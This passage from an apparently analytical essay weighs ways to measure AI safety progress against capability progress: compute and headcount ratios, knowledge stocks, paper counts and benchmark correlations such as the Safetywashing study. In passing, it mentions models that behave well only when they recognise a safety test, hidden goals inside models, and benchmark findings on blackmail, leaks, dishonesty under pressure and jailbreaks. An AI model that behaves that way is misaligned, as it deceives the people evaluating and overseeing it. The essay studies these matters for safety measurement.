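The 10 points in the last row are an invented figure for work such as preference training. The broadest ratio is five times the narrowest, even though the chips did the same work in all three cases. Anthropic's own estimate is also sensitive to how work is classified. If a tenth of its research compute went to work that advanced safety and capability equally, counting that tenth as safety would raise the safety share from 6% to 16% and the ratio from 0.064 to 0.19.

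Even the narrow row may overstate safety effort. Research with minimal capability effects is whatever remains after removing capabilities research, so it could include work unrelated to safety, such as an experiment on the layout of a chat application.

Dean and Larsen admit that "non-capabilities" compute is hard to define crisply. They think the exact line matters little so long as a company can't use this compute in ways that have large effects on capability. That is sensible for verifying that a company has slowed down, because a company that wanted to evade a slowdown would relabel capability research as safety, and a strict rule makes this harder. But the rule also undercounts safety effort, so someone who wants to measure that effort should use a different rule or report several.

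### Targets stated as input shares

Several proposals set a target for safety's share of inputs. Gan reports that machine learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called in 2024 for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. If the rest goes entirely to capability work, the ratio of safety to capability spending is at least 0.5. The target is broader than alignment because it includes ethical use, and budgets include salaries, so a company could meet it while devoting far less than a third of its research compute to safety.

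The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, has proposed minimum shares of compute for certain uses. In the example that Gan cites, at least 70% of a company's compute would serve customers and at least 25% would go to published safety research, leaving at most 5% for capability research. That is a tenth of capability research's share in Gan's full-speed laboratory. Outsiders could inspect the published safety research, but safety work that a company would rather keep secret would not count toward the 25%.

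| Figure | Share of what | Input ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's disclosure, one week in July 2026: 6% | Research compute | 0.064 |
| Gan's full-speed assumption: 5% | All compute, with 50% for capability | 0.10 |
| Call by Bengio and co-authors: at least a third | Research and development budget | At least 0.5 |
| AI Futures Project's example: at least 25%, with 70% for customers | All compute | At least 5 |

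Of the last two targets, the call for a third is higher than the 25% floor as a percentage. As a ratio of safety to capability research, however, the floor is ten times as demanding, because it mostly cuts capability research and raises the safety share only to a quarter.

A percentage target also needs to specify when the total is measured. According to Gan, OpenAI pledged in 2023 to spend 20% of the compute it had secured to date, over four years, on aligning superintelligent AI. This was a fixed amount of compute. If OpenAI's total compute doubled every six months, the rate Gan uses for illustration, that amount would equal 5% of the total after one year and 1.25% after two. OpenAI could therefore have kept its pledge while its safety share fell below Anthropic's 6%.

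Policy proposals can rely on inputs without naming a percentage. IFP, a think tank in Washington, would define "pacing" AI as moving resources away from risky kinds of automated AI research once that research crosses a threshold. The resources would go either to spreading the benefits of AI or to making further automation safer. This definition also commits compute and talent to particular uses without specifying what they will achieve.

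### Twenty times the compute, 2.74 times the learning

An input ratio would measure progress if each dollar or chip-hour bought the same amount of safety, whoever spent it and however much had already been spent. No one expects this to hold exactly, and Gan's model shows how badly it can fail. The model has a learning multiplier, y(s), which gives the speed of safety learning when safety gets a share s of all compute. The speed at the usual share, s₀ = 5%, counts as 1:

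y(s) = 0.5 + 0.5 × √(s / s₀)

In the formula y = 0.5 + 0.5√(s/s₀), the first 0.5 is learning that needs no dedicated compute, such as what a laboratory finds out by studying the models it has already released. The second term has diminishing returns, since four times the compute only doubles it. If all compute goes to safety, s/s₀ is 20 and y is 0.5 + 0.5 × 4.47 = 2.74.

| Safety share of compute | Multiple of the usual share | Speed of learning |
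|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.50 |
| 5% | 1 | 1.00 |
| 10% | 2 | 1.21 |
| 25% | 5 | 1.62 |
| 100% | 20 | 2.74 |

Doubling the share of compute used for safety increases learning by about a fifth. Raising that share to the AI Futures Project's minimum of 25% would multiply safety compute by five and learning by 1.6.

Capability research has diminishing returns in the model too. Its speed varies with the square root of the compute it gets, so cutting its share from 50% to 5% slows it to 32% of its former speed at the same date and level of capability. The floors would raise the input ratio from 0.1 to 5, a factor of 50. Safety learning would run 1.62 times as fast and capability research 0.32 times as fast, so the ratio between the two speeds would improve by a factor of about 5, which is still large but only a tenth of the increase in the input ratio.

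Gan presents the formula as an assumption. One variant in the second paper supposes that nine-tenths of safety learning needs no dedicated compute, and another uses much steeper diminishing returns. With either change, the full twentyfold increase in compute produces only about 1.4 times as much learning. If learning were proportional to compute, the increase would produce 20 times as much. The same input ratio is compatible with anything between 1.4 and 20, and the right value depends on how safety research works, which spending records don't show.

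Gan's model contains another difference between effort and progress, which grows over time. In the main version, safety learning depends on safety's share of compute, while capability research depends on the amount of compute it gets and on how good the laboratory's own models are at research. If safety's share stays at 5% and capability research's at 50% for the 18 months of the full-speed scenario, the input ratio stays at 0.1. Over that time, compute grows eightfold, which multiplies the speed of capability research by √8, or 2.8, and the better models multiply it by another 10. By the end, capability research is 28 times as fast as at the start, while safety learning is no faster.

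This is not a prediction, since safety research may gain something from eight times the compute, and Gan also tries versions in which it does. But anyone who cites a steady input ratio as evidence that safety is keeping pace assumes that extra resources and better AI tools help safety and capability research equally.

### Headcount when the researchers are software

Counting people avoids some of these problems. A headcount includes safety research that depends on expertise but uses few chips, and people are easier to count than insights. But headcount is a good measure of effort only if researchers do roughly comparable amounts of work, and AI tools have weakened that assumption. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's engineers now ship on average eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Lines of code are a poor measure of research, but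 even a twofold real gain would double a laboratory's effective labour without changing its headcount.

The number of AI agents is a poor measure of research effort. Soni reports that in August 2026 about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time. If safety and capability agents use the same amount of compute each, Anthropic's 12% safety share for AI-run research would make 3,600 of them safety researchers, a count few people would accept. The number of agents also depends on how engineers divide up the tasks. If one agent hands its work to ten others, the count rises to eleven, though the work to be done is the same. In METR's November tests, models were weaker where tasks needed judgment, so if safety research needs more judgment than capability research, the same number of agents adds less labour to safety.

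One remedy is to weight agents by the compute they use. That gives a stable unit, but headcount then becomes a compute share under another name, and human researchers vanish from the count because they use no chips to think. Another is to treat labour and compute as separate inputs and combine them. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to

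labour^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

where labour can be human or AI. Doubling the labour while compute stays fixed multiplies progress by 2^0.55, or 1.46, because the extra researchers have to share the same chips for their experiments.

Suppose a laboratory gives safety 20% of its labour and 6% of its research compute, and capability the rest. The labour ratio is 20/80, or 0.25, and the compute ratio is 6/94, or 0.064. If safety research followed Greenblatt's formula for software progress, the combined ratio would be 0.25^0.55 × 0.064^0.45, or about 0.14. The labour ratio alone would overstate safety's relative effort almost twofold, and the compute ratio alone would understate it by about half. Nothing shows that the formula fits safety research, though, and labour should have a larger exponent there if Anthropic is right that some safety work relies on human expertise.

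Leaving out an input can distort explanations of progress. METR estimated that AI caused 80% of the past year's acceleration in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic had good reason to expand its research compute as AI made its researchers more productive, and that accounting for this expansion brings AI's share below 50%. The calculation concerns capability, but an account of safety progress that counted researchers and ignored compute would be distorted in the same way.

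Unlike the other inputs, human headcount still measures how many people can judge the results, and perhaps how many can object to them. It also matters for research that takes years however many agents work on it. It was an adequate measure of total research effort when tools were similar everywhere, but it is now a poor one at any laboratory that runs thousands of agents.

### What input ratios are good for

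A company can promise how much it will spend on research, but not what it will discover. It controls its compute directly, and outsiders can check how it used much of that compute. Gan cites work showing that compute can be detected and measured, and that cloud providers can see whether a job trains a model or runs one. Telling safety research from capability research is harder, because the two can look the same from outside.

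Dean and Larsen propose that AI companies publish how they split their compute between capabilities and other work, such as safety. A company would log all its chip-hours with details of each job, such as who started it and, for research jobs, which code and data it used. It would convert hours on different chips into one unit, such as hours on Nvidia's H100, and publish the conversion rates, because the rates can change the split if safety and capability teams use different chips. AI classifiers and people would sort the jobs. The company would then publish the split, perhaps every two weeks, with descriptions of perhaps 30 of its non-capabilities projects, sampled in proportion to compute. A third-party auditor would verify the split.

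The sampling provides some check on mislabelling. If a tenth of the supposedly non-capabilities compute were really capabilities work, the chance that none of 30 sampled projects came from that tenth would be 0.9^30, or about 4%. The auditor would still have to recognise such a project from its description, and people disagree about what counts as capabilities work.

Accuracy is a second limit. Dean and Larsen consider their basic method too weak to verify a slowdown if a company is trying to cheat, and argue that extra measures could hold the error to about 6%. That error matters little for checking the slowdown in their example, where capabilities research falls from 66% of compute to 20%. But if the 6% refers to all compute, it is larger than the 4% that the example company spends on research with minimal capability effects. In that case, an audit could confirm that a company had cut capabilities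 research by two-thirds but could not show whether its safety research had doubled.

The features that make input ratios suitable for commitments also make them nearly useless for judging a single project. A preference-training project has one compute bill and one payroll, and neither shows how much the project improved the model's safety and how much it improved its usefulness. A strict sorting rule counts all of this spending as capability work, so the project's ratio is zero. A rule that counts alignment work as safety puts all of it under safety, so the denominator is zero and the ratio is undefined. The project's effect on safety and capability depends on what it found, so judging it requires measuring its results.

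## Stocks of knowledge and results that belong to both sides

A project uses up its money and chip-hours, but later researchers can still use its findings. Economists who study growth therefore treat research effort as a flow and knowledge as a stock that it adds to. If S and C are stocks of knowledge, then ΔS and ΔC are the knowledge a project adds to each. These changes are closer to what people mean by "advances safety more than capability" than the share of payroll spent on safety.

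### Clean and dirty technology

Climate economics has a model with two rival stocks of knowledge. Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues (2012), in *The Environment and Directed Technical Change*, describe an economy that makes its goods from a clean input and a dirty one, such as renewable and fossil energy. Each input has a technology level, A_c or A_d, which is the average productivity of the machines that make it. Scientists choose which technology to work on, and the level changes from one period to the next according to

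new A = (1 + γ × η × s) × old A

where s is the share of scientists working on that technology, η is a scientist's chance of success, and γ is the proportion by which a success improves a machine. Suppose γ × η is 2% for both technologies. If the scientists split evenly, both levels grow by 1% and the relative stock A_c/A_d doesn't change. If they all work on clean technology, A_c grows by 2% and A_d stands still. A clean sector that starts at a quarter of the dirty sector's level would catch up after 70 periods.

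The relative stock of clean to dirty technology, A_c/A_d, has the same form as the level ratio S/C, but the model uses it to predict where researchers will go. Scientists follow profits, and research builds on existing technology, so they are drawn to the more advanced sector. Higher prices in the less advanced sector have the opposite effect, but this effect is weaker when the two inputs are good substitutes. An economy that starts with better dirty technology then puts all its research into dirty technology and ends in environmental disaster. If the inputs are close enough substitutes and the environment is still in good condition, a temporary subsidy for clean research prevents this. Once A_c/A_d is high enough, scientists keep choosing clean technology without the subsidy. Delaying the subsidy widens the technology gap, so the subsidy has to last longer.

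Even in this model, A_c/A_d doesn't measure danger. The environment deteriorates according to how much dirty input the economy produces. When the inputs are weaker substitutes, that amount can grow even if no one improves dirty technology, because better clean technology makes the whole economy richer and a richer economy uses more of both inputs. Suppose the elasticity of substitution is 1.2 (above 1, the inputs are substitutes) and machines account for a third of production. If only clean technology improves, by 2% a period, dirty production eventually grows by about 0.4% a period. A_c/A_d rises forever and the disaster still happens, much as the five teams in the invented field raised the level ratio at every step on their way to a dangerous system.

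The analogy with AI has another weak point. Clean energy reduces emissions by replacing dirty energy, but safety knowledge doesn't replace capability, because a safe and useful system needs both.

### Sorting patents and sorting papers

Researchers can estimate such stocks from patents. *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change* (Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues, 2016) studied inventions in the car industry, using the codes that patent offices assign to describe each patent's technology. It counted a patent as clean if its code covered electric, hybrid or hydrogen vehicles, and as dirty if it covered the internal combustion engine. Most patents are worth very little, so the study concentrated on inventions with patents in Europe, Japan and the United States. There were 6,419 clean and 18,652 dirty inventions in this group, a ratio of 0.34. The ratio among all patent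 applications in the data was 0.28.

The study turned yearly patent counts into stocks by the perpetual inventory method. Each year's stock is the previous year's stock, minus a fraction for knowledge that has gone out of date, plus the new patents. Firms with a larger stock of clean patents went on to produce more clean inventions, and the same was true of dirty patents and inventions.

This sorting works because patent examiners have already classified every invention for their own purposes, and because a device's type largely determines its effect on emissions. A better cylinder head, for example, is useful only in a car with a combustion engine. Some patents are harder to sort. Electronic fuel injection reduces the fuel an engine burns but also makes petrol cars more attractive to buy, so it could raise or lower total emissions. Aghion and colleagues called such patents "grey", counted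 them as dirty in their main results, and then ran separate estimates for them. They counted hybrids as clean, although hybrids have combustion engines.

Nobody codes AI papers this way. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University points out that AI safety has no authoritative journal, no single category in the leading repositories and no widely accepted standard for what belongs in it. Codes would not solve the whole problem, because some training methods, such as preference training, make a model both easier to control and more useful. The grey cases among car patents are a subclass of engine parts, but in AI they include some of the main techniques for making models behave as intended.

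### Counting safety papers

Because there are no codes to rely on, people who count safety papers write their own definition and have a language model apply it. The best-documented recent count is in *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026), a study of how seldom safety research deals with racial harm. It covers 69,290 papers accepted at ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. It defines safety as research on aligning, understanding or securing highly capable systems against dangers such as misuse and loss of control. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of that year's papers) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%).

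A language model read each title and abstract and assigned the paper to one class: safety, ethics, reliability or general machine learning. The safety and ethics candidates were then coded in more detail with a longer prompt, and Silva dropped those in which safety or ethics was only a side issue, including 31% of the safety candidates.

To check the classification, Silva had a model from a different family repeat the work on samples. The two models agreed on the class of about 95% of papers and on 85% of the decisions about side issues. One of the study's authors then judged every label on which they disagreed and sided with the original labels in 96 of 131 cases. However, in the 30 disagreements over whether to keep a paper at the first stage, the original model was wrong 18 times, always by keeping a paper it should have dropped. The check can't detect mistakes that both models made, so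 it doesn't give an error rate for the 6.4%. Small errors matter because safety papers are rare. If the procedure wrongly labelled 1% of the other papers from 2025 as safety, that would be about 190 papers, or 15% of the safety total.

The definition of safety matters more than errors in classifying papers. In *Mind the Gap!*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) used a list of keywords and a language model to find safety and ethics papers. Their broader definition of safety includes the robustness and explainability of ordinary models. Silva matched 1,882 of the papers they called safety with her own data, where only 27% were classed as safety and nearly a third as general machine learning.

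| Count | Papers covered | Safety share |
|---|---|---|
| Silva | Ten conferences, 2025 | 6.4% |
| *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* | Two conferences, 2026 | 8.3% |
| ETO | English-language AI articles, 2018–2023 | About 2% |

The forum post *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* used a similar method on three leading machine-learning conferences, though its 2026 figure covers only two because the third had not yet taken place. It gives no error rate and calls the border with neighbouring topics "inherently fuzzy". ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* has by far the broadest definition yet finds the smallest share. It counts any research on getting AI systems to work as intended without harmful side effects, about 45,000 articles, but divides by all AI research, including applied work that never reaches a top conference. Its classifier is a model trained on rough labels,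 and ETO warns of false positives. Safety articles averaged 28 citations, compared with 16 for AI articles in general, so safety's share of citations was higher than its share of articles, at about 3.5%.

None of these shares is a ratio of safety to capability, because the remainder includes ethics, learning theory and scientific applications. Dividing 6.4 by 93.6 would count a paper on protein folding as capability research. The two conference counts also miss results that appear elsewhere, and all three counts miss unpublished results. Safety researchers publish much of their work as blog posts and preprints, while companies have commercial reasons to keep capability results secret, and no one knows which omission is larger. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, a similar count of companies' publications, calls its result an accurate measurement of a variable with a dubious connection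 to the one of interest.

### Results that belong to both sides

Silva and the forum post assign each paper to exactly one class. Roytburg and Miller put 609 of their 6,442 papers in a mixed category, but that category combines safety and ethics. Results that advance both safety and capability therefore count toward only one side. There may be many such results, since research on alignment training makes up 398 of Silva's 2,182 safety papers, and much of it probably makes models more useful too.

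Suppose a field has produced 40 results that advance only safety, 400 that advance only capability and 60 that advance both, all equally important. There are four obvious ways to treat the joint results.

| Treatment of joint results | Safety | Capability | Ratio | Ratio after 60 more joint results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 40 | 400 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Count them on both sides | 100 | 460 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
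| Count them only as capability | 40 | 460 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Count them only as safety | 100 | 400 | 0.25 | 0.40 |

The last column matters more than the spread between 0.09 and 0.25. If the field spends the next year entirely on joint work, its ratio rises, falls or stays the same depending on how that work is counted.

When the level ratio is between 0 and 1, the counting rule alone determines whether a new joint result raises or lowers it, because a project raises the level ratio exactly when its own ratio is higher. A joint result counted on both sides adds 1 to safety and 1 to capability, so its own ratio is 1 and it raises the level ratio. In the example, one more such result takes the level ratio from 100/460 (0.2174) to 101/461 (0.2191). A joint result counted only as capability adds 0 to safety and 1 to capability, so its own ratio is 0 and it lowers the level ratio, in the example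 from 40/460 (0.0870) to 40/461 (0.0868).

Splitting the credit for joint results doesn't avoid the problem. If each one counts as w for safety and 1 − w for capability, the field's ratio is (40 + 60w) / (460 − 60w). Another joint result raises this ratio if w is more than 1/11, which is safety's share of the 440 unmixed results, and lowers it if w is less. An even split gives a ratio of 0.16, which more joint work would raise.

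Counting a joint result on both sides best fits the idea of a stock, because the result adds to both. But a rise in the resulting ratio doesn't show that risk fell. If a result adds one unit to each side, it passes the exchange-rate test ΔS > k × ΔC only when k < 1, where k is the safety progress needed to offset one unit of capability progress. Counting the result only as capability ignores its safety benefit, and counting it only as safety treats its capability effect as harmless. The dispute over whether preference training was good for safety is largely about k, so a counting rule can't settle it.

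Energy researchers can test a rule for handling grey patents by checking whether it leads to correct predictions about carbon dioxide emissions, which they can measure. AI researchers have no comparable measurement of total risk.

### Compute saved at fixed performance

Capability knowledge has one established unit. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls a model more efficient than another if it needs less compute to reach the same performance. Algorithmic progress is the factor by which better methods cut the compute needed for a fixed level of performance. If training a model to a given score took 900,000 chip-hours last year and takes 300,000 this year on the same chips, the methods have improved threefold.

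The unit has a true zero and doesn't depend on the benchmark's scale, because scores are used only to identify equally good models. It also measures knowledge by its effect, so papers that save nothing add nothing to this stock, however many there are.

| Source | Improvement in efficiency | Effect over three years |
|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2 to 6 times a year | 8 to 216 times |
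| *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements* | About 3 times a year | 27 times |
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, quoting earlier work | 22,000 times in ten years | 20 times |
| The same paper, for small training runs | Perhaps 20 times in ten years | 2.5 times |

The report's range and the threefold figure in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) both come from 2024 work, probably the same study, so they don't confirm each other. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho, Denain and colleagues combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one capability scale, the method behind the Epoch index, and used it to estimate how fast efficiency improves. Their estimates are higher than the earlier ones but broadly consistent with them.

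*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) raises a more serious difficulty, because the saving from better methods depends on the level of performance one fixes. For training runs of about 10^16 arithmetic operations, tiny by current standards, a decade of better methods might have saved only a factor of 20, less than the factor of 32 that the paper gives for improvements in chips over the same time. At larger scales the same methods save far more. The measured growth in capability knowledge therefore differs at each level of performance.

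The unit also fails for results that make something possible for the first time. If the old methods could not have reached a given score with any amount of compute, the saving is infinite or undefined. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions such qualitatively new capabilities alongside gains in efficiency.

### What a safety unit would have to hold fixed

The obvious counterpart for safety is to fix a standard and measure how much the compute needed to meet it has fallen. Suppose the standard is that skilled attackers with 20 hours each get weapon instructions out of a model no more than 1% of the time. If meeting it used to take 8,000 chip-hours of extra training and now takes 2,000, safety knowledge has improved fourfold. This measure resembles the safety tax, the resources needed to make a system safe to a stated standard.

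Measuring safety progress requires holding more constant than measuring capability progress, where a researcher only has to fix a score. The safety standard, the attackers and the model all have to stay the same, because last year's safeguards may not hold against new attack methods or on a stronger model. The model's usefulness also has to stay the same, or the easiest way to meet the standard would be a model that refuses everything. Checking the result can be harder too, because a model that recognised a safety test might behave well only during the test, whereas it can't influence the correct answer to a maths problem.

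Holding all this fixed causes a problem for measuring safety that it doesn't cause for capability. Reaching last year's capability more cheaply is still progress in capability, but making last year's model safe more cheaply is less reassuring, because the safeguards that matter are those for the next model, which can do more harm when one fails. If the safety standard instead rises with each new model, the unit changes every year and the yearly gains no longer multiply into a total. For the hardest problem, making a system safe when it is more capable than the people who oversee it, no method is known to meet the standard at any price, so there is no cost for new research to reduce.

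Even a perfect unit for safety progress would not show how much safety progress equals a given amount of capability progress. Suppose a hypothetical safety method cuts the compute for a task from 8,000 chip-hours to 2,000 in the same year that better training methods cut a run from 900,000 chip-hours to 300,000. Safety made the larger proportional gain, fourfold against threefold, but capability research saved 100 times as many chip-hours. Both comparisons use compute, and neither shows whether the next model will be more dangerous than the last.

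### When knowledge doesn't add up

Counting results and dividing the totals assumes that knowledge is additive, but a single insight may make years of earlier work obsolete or make an old idea useful for the first time.

The history of language models supports the objection. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes 72% of the gains, measured in logarithms at 2023 levels of compute, to the move from LSTMs, an older kind of neural network, to Transformers, the design behind current language models. Most of the rest came from a better balance between model size and training data. If the total gain had been a thousandfold, for example, the Transformer would account for a factor of about 145 and everything else for a factor of 7. A paper count gives the Transformer the same weight as any other paper, and it still includes every refinement of LSTMs, although few people now use them.

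Economists estimate stocks of knowledge with the perpetual inventory method, which adds each year's new results and writes off a fraction of the existing stock. The estimate depends heavily on that fraction. If a field steadily produces 100 safety results and 1,000 capability results a year, the yearly ratio is 0.10. A stock that gains N results a year and loses a fraction d settles at N/d. If 30% of safety results go out of date each year because models keep changing, and 10% of capability results do, the stocks settle at 333 and 10,000, a ratio of 0.033. If the two rates are swapped, the ratio is 0.30. The published paper counts are yearly flows with no depreciation.

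The better remedy is to measure the stock as the clean and dirty model does, by the productivity of the machines in use. When a better invention replaces an old one, the old one stops counting without anyone having to subtract it. The same is true when the stock is measured by compute saved at fixed performance. The objection therefore rules out counting papers, but not measuring the stock by what people can do with the knowledge.

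Credit for a single project is hard to assign when its results overlap with another project's or depend on them. Suppose that either of two training methods alone halves the compute a model needs, and that together they cut it to a third because they partly overlap. The first to appear improves efficiency by a factor of 2 and the second by a factor of 1.5, so each method's credit depends on which came first. The problem is worse when two results depend on each other. A technique that detects a hidden goal inside a model protects nobody until someone can also remove the goal. Once both techniques exist, taking either one away would remove all the protection, so the whole gain can correctly be counted as each project's ΔS. The two values then add up to twice the safety that the field gained.

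## Benchmark scores

Researchers can measure the effect of a particular method by running the same tests on a model with and without it and comparing the scores. A count of papers cannot show this effect. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) proposed judging safety research by such comparisons, using tests of both safety and capability.

### Capabilities externalities

Hendrycks and Mazeika point out that a more intelligent model avoids some failures more easily but can also do more damage, by itself or in the hands of a malicious user. A higher safety score is therefore ambiguous if the model also became more capable. Suppose a researcher tries to improve on model A. Model B scores higher on the safety metric and the same on general capabilities, while model C scores higher on both. Hendrycks and Mazeika call C's gain in general capabilities a capabilities externality,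 because it is a side effect of pursuing the safety goal.

Work on safety and work on capability can each improve the other. Pretraining, in which a model first learns from a large body of data, raises accuracy and also makes models more robust. Preference training raises general capability because users prefer smarter models. Training for truthfulness also raises capability, since being truthful partly means being accurate.

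They propose first measuring how much a method improves a safety metric, such as accuracy under attack, and then measuring its effect on scores that correlate with general capability, such as accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of images. They speak loosely of improving a "safety-capabilities ratio", but they don't divide one score by the other. They ask whether safety improved more than it would have by default. In their example, ordinary image models get better at anomaly detection, the ability to notice inputs unlike those in the training data, as their ImageNet accuracy rises. A method that only moves a model along this trend therefore makes it no safer than progress in capability would have.

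If b is the slope of the trend, a method beats the default when

ΔS > b × ΔC.

If ordinary models gain half a point of anomaly detection for each point of accuracy, a method that adds 5 points of detection and 4 of accuracy beats the trend by 5 − 0.5 × 4, or 3 points. The method could still fail the exchange-rate test, because b measures only how much the safety score usually rises with capability. If the exchange rate k were 2, the method would need 2 × 4, or 8 points of detection, and would fall 3 short.

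Hendrycks and Mazeika also give stricter advice that avoids this difficulty. They say cautious researchers should choose work with almost no capabilities externalities. ΔC is then close to zero, so a real gain in safety passes the test for any reasonable k. They expect the rest of the field to supply the more capable models that some people say are needed to study long-term safety problems, and they say that plenty of neglected safety problems don't need those models.

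### The Safetywashing study

The two steps work only if the safety metric measures something other than capability. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart, Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2024) tested whether popular safety benchmarks meet this condition. The title refers to presenting capability improvements as progress on safety.

They collected the scores of 26 chat models and 27 base models (models that have not yet had the training that turns them into assistants) on twelve capability benchmarks, which cover subjects such as school maths and medicine. The scores form a benchmark matrix B with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Ren and colleagues rescaled every column to have mean 0 and variance 1, so that a benchmark with widely spread scores would not dominate. Principal component analysis then finds the weighted combination of benchmarks along which the models differ most,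 called the first principal component or PC₁. A model's capability score is its row of the matrix multiplied by those weights:

capability score of model i = (B · PC₁)ᵢ

This single number captured 70.8% of the variance among chat models and 78.3% among base models.

They ran the same models on safety benchmarks, adjusted the scores so that higher always meant safer, and calculated the Spearman correlation between safety and capability. This correlation compares only how the models rank on each measure. It is 100% if the two rankings are identical, −100% if one is the reverse of the other, and near zero if they are unrelated. Correlations between safety and training compute were similar in most cases.

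| Area | Benchmark | Correlation with capability, chat models |
|---|---|---|
| Human preference | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Human preference | Chatbot Arena | 62.1% |
| Ethics, knowledge | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Ethics, behaviour | MACHIAVELLI | −49.9% |
| Ethics, behaviour | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Bias | CrowS-Pairs | 28.5% |
| Bias | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
| Bias | BBQ, ambiguous questions | −37.3% |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
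| Scalable oversight | GPQA | 77.7% |
| Scalable oversight | QuALITY | 88.8% |
| Calibration | Brier score | 95.5% (with accuracy) |
| Calibration | Root mean squared calibration error | 20.1% (with accuracy) |
| Robustness to tricky text | ANLI | 81.5% |
| Resistance to jailbreaks | Three kinds of attack | −28.4% to −42.8% |
| Misuse | WMDP, three subjects | −81.1% to −87.5% |
| Following strict rules | IFEval | 57.8% |
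| Following strict rules under attack | RuLES Red Team | 16.1% |

Around half of the benchmarks correlated highly with capability, including tests of what a model knows about ethics but not tests of how it behaves. Ren and colleagues advise against relying on that distinction without measuring the correlation. Results also varied within a single benchmark. BBQ's ambiguous questions, which test whether a model falls back on stereotypes, had a correlation of −37.3%, while its disambiguated questions, which check reading comprehension, had a correlation of 76.8%. Some developers have nonetheless reported the disambiguated scores as a safety result.

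As reference points for a high correlation, Ren and colleagues cite the 81.5% correlation between the maths sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, and the 67.5% average correlation among their capability benchmarks. They treat anything below 40% as low, but they don't calculate that cutoff from these figures. Even if the 26 chat models were a random sample, an observed correlation of 40% would be compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about 0% to 70%. The models aren't a random sample, since eight are different sizes of one model, Qwen1.5.

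The results are dated. The strongest chat models in the main analysis were Mixtral 8x22B and Llama-3 70B, and closed models up to GPT-4o appear only in an appendix. The correlations also depended on which models were included. Resistance to human-written jailbreaks, for example, correlated with capability at −79.2% among base models and −31.4% among chat models.

### Newer models and other benchmarks

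Later researchers have mostly asked the same question about other safety tests instead of rerunning the 2024 ones. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 on four benchmarks for AI agents. It measured capability by combining scores on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

One of the four, R-Judge, asks a model to label records of an agent's actions as safe or unsafe. Its headline score correlated at 76% with MMLU, much like TruthfulQA in the older study. The share of harmless records that a model correctly labelled harmless correlated at only 16%, although both figures come from the same answers. The 16% correlation had been 85% when Wang and colleagues had tested only nine models. Two safety benchmarks also seemed to trade off against each other, with a correlation of −64% among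 seven models, but this shrank to 2% among eighteen. Small panels of models can apparently produce strong correlations by chance, and many published comparisons use them.

More capable models again did not behave reliably better. Among 21 models, capability had a −44% correlation with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. Among 40 models, the correlation was −16%, but the data were too noisy to show whether the two correlations really differed.

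*The MASK Benchmark* (2025) separates honesty from accuracy by testing whether a model under pressure contradicts its own stated beliefs. Across 27 models, accuracy correlated at 87.3% with training compute, but highly capable models were not necessarily more honest. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) tested nine models and their successors on the same 40 scenarios. The main measure of misbehaviour fell in five successors and rose in four. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026) scores 15 models on how they handle human-rights scenarios. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability and 0.09 lower on avoiding harm. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), a survey of 40 benchmarks, found preliminary reports that more capable models are easier to attack or misbehave more on their own.

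On newer models, some safety scores still follow capability closely and others don't. The proportion of about half may not hold, because it depended on which benchmarks were popular in 2024.

### Correlation, slope and the effect of one technique

A correlation across models shows whether more capable models tend to score higher on safety, but not how much higher. If five models, ordered from least to most capable, score 90.1, 90.2, 90.3, 90.4 and 90.5 on a safety test, the Spearman correlation is 100%, though the most capable model scores 0.4 points higher than the least capable.

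The slope is the change in the safety score for each unit of capability, so it determines how many points a developer gains just by building a stronger model. Ren and colleagues consider a benchmark most open to safetywashing when its correlation and slope are both high. MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games that tests for power-seeking and harm, had a correlation of −49.9% but a low slope, because its scores hardly changed between models. Like the project ratio, a slope depends on the units of both scales, so slopes from different studies can be compared only if the units match.

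Neither number gives the effect of one technique on one model. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration (how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy), shows why. It is the average squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome, counted as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. It splits into two parts:

Brier score = average of (p − c)² + average of p(1 − p)

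Here c is the confidence the model states and p is the share of answers at that confidence that are right. The first part is the calibration error. The second does not depend on c, and it shrinks as accuracy rises above 50%. A model that is right 90% of the time but always states 60% confidence gets 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18. A model that is right half the time and always states 50% confidence is perfectly calibrated but gets a worse score, 0 + 0.25 = 0.25.

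Comparing Brier scores across models therefore mostly compares their accuracy, which is why the correlation was 95.5% and why the benchmark is a poor way to rank models by calibration. It is still a reasonable way to test a calibration method. If the method changes only how a model states its confidence, the model's accuracy stays the same, so a better Brier score does reflect better confidence.

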